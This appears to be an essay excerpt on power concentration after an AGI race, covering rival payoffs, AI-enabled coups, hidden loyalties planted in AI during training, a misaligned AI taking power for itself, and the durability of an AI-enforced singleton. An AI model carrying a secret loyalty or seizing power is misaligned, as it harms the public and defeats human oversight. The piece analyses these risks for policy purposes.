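| Nobody takes the risk | 90 | 10 |
| Only the rival takes the risk | 56 | 14 |
| Both take the risk | 44 | 5 |

When only the rival gambles, the rival gains and the winner loses 34 points. The winner would be even worse off if it gambled too. Its better options are to stop the rival by force or to compensate it for not gambling. The rival needs only a little more than 4 extra points to prefer a deal, so they should be able to agree if the winner can check that the rival keeps its side of the deal.

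Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a small group of people with Stone Age technology has violently resisted outsiders. Despite having far better technology, no one has found a morally acceptable way to impose their will on the islanders. India could occupy the island if it were willing to kill people and expose the survivors to new diseases, but it has little to gain. The islanders have kept their independence, but they have almost no influence beyond their shores because they can't threaten anyone there. A defeated state with a few hidden weapons could still threaten others, so it would be far harder to ignore.

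### Rivals inside the winning side

A foreign competitor has to catch up with the leader, but an executive, engineer or official on the winning side may already have access to its best AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a person or a small group could use that AI to seize power.

Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. Suppose a plotter needs 50 accomplices and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is only 8 per cent. If AI can do the work of 48 of them, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

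Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps train an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might be hard to detect and might pass to later systems the AI helped build. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is especially good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. For example, a chief executive might restrict the best model to a small circle before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

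They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, inspect it for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. Katzke and Futerman similarly compare AI to soldiers, who should refuse illegal orders. They think an AI would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

Any one official would have less complete control over such an AI. A president who wanted to use it against a foreign rival might have to convince a court, a legislature or the AI itself that the order was lawful. The country would still own the AGI, but nobody in it could ignore the need for other people's consent.

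Secrecy makes these safeguards harder to apply, because fewer people can notice a hidden loyalty. A foreign government could also recruit one of the few people with access. It would not need to catch up in AI if it could influence what the leader's AI did.

A plotter who replaces human accomplices with AI also runs a risk, because he has to let the AI act without the people who would normally check its work. If it is misaligned, he may end up helping it take power for itself.

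### Would a singleton last?

Suppose the winner avoids all this, disarms its rivals and becomes a singleton. Past empires and dictatorships fell when rulers died without an accepted successor, armies changed sides, subjects rebelled or foreign enemies won. A singleton has no foreign enemies by definition, and AGI might remove some of the other causes.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill argues that several developments fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes would have extremely persistent effects. One is the creation of AGI-enforced institutions. An AI police force would not age, and it might keep enforcing the same rules after everyone who wrote them had died. MacAskill also lists a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the design of new beings, and the first immortal beings. An immortal dictator would never need a successor,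 and one who could modify his own mind might use that ability to keep his views from ever changing.

MacAskill writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, that he is "not very confident" that any of this will happen, but he considers such events likely enough to make work on steering them very valuable.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, an idea he calls lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names this idea as one of the weakest parts of his case. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

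A singleton would have to be extremely reliable to last for a very long time. With a constant 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400. For a million years, the risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. The risk might fall over time as the regime found and repaired its weaknesses, but no government has lasted long enough to test these figures.

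Some causes of collapse would remain. The AI systems that enforce the rules would need repairs and upgrades, and a mistake in a repair or upgrade could change which rules they enforced. If several people shared power, they could fall out. Distance would also become a problem if the singleton spread to other stars. The nearest is more than four light years away, so an order to put down a rebellion there would arrive more than eight years after the rebellion began.

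A singleton that collapsed after 200 years would have dominated its former rivals for longer than the United States has been a great power. Those rivals could compete again after the collapse if the singleton had left them their territory, languages and governments, as many empires did with conquered peoples. If it had destroyed or absorbed them, new contenders would probably come from within the singleton.
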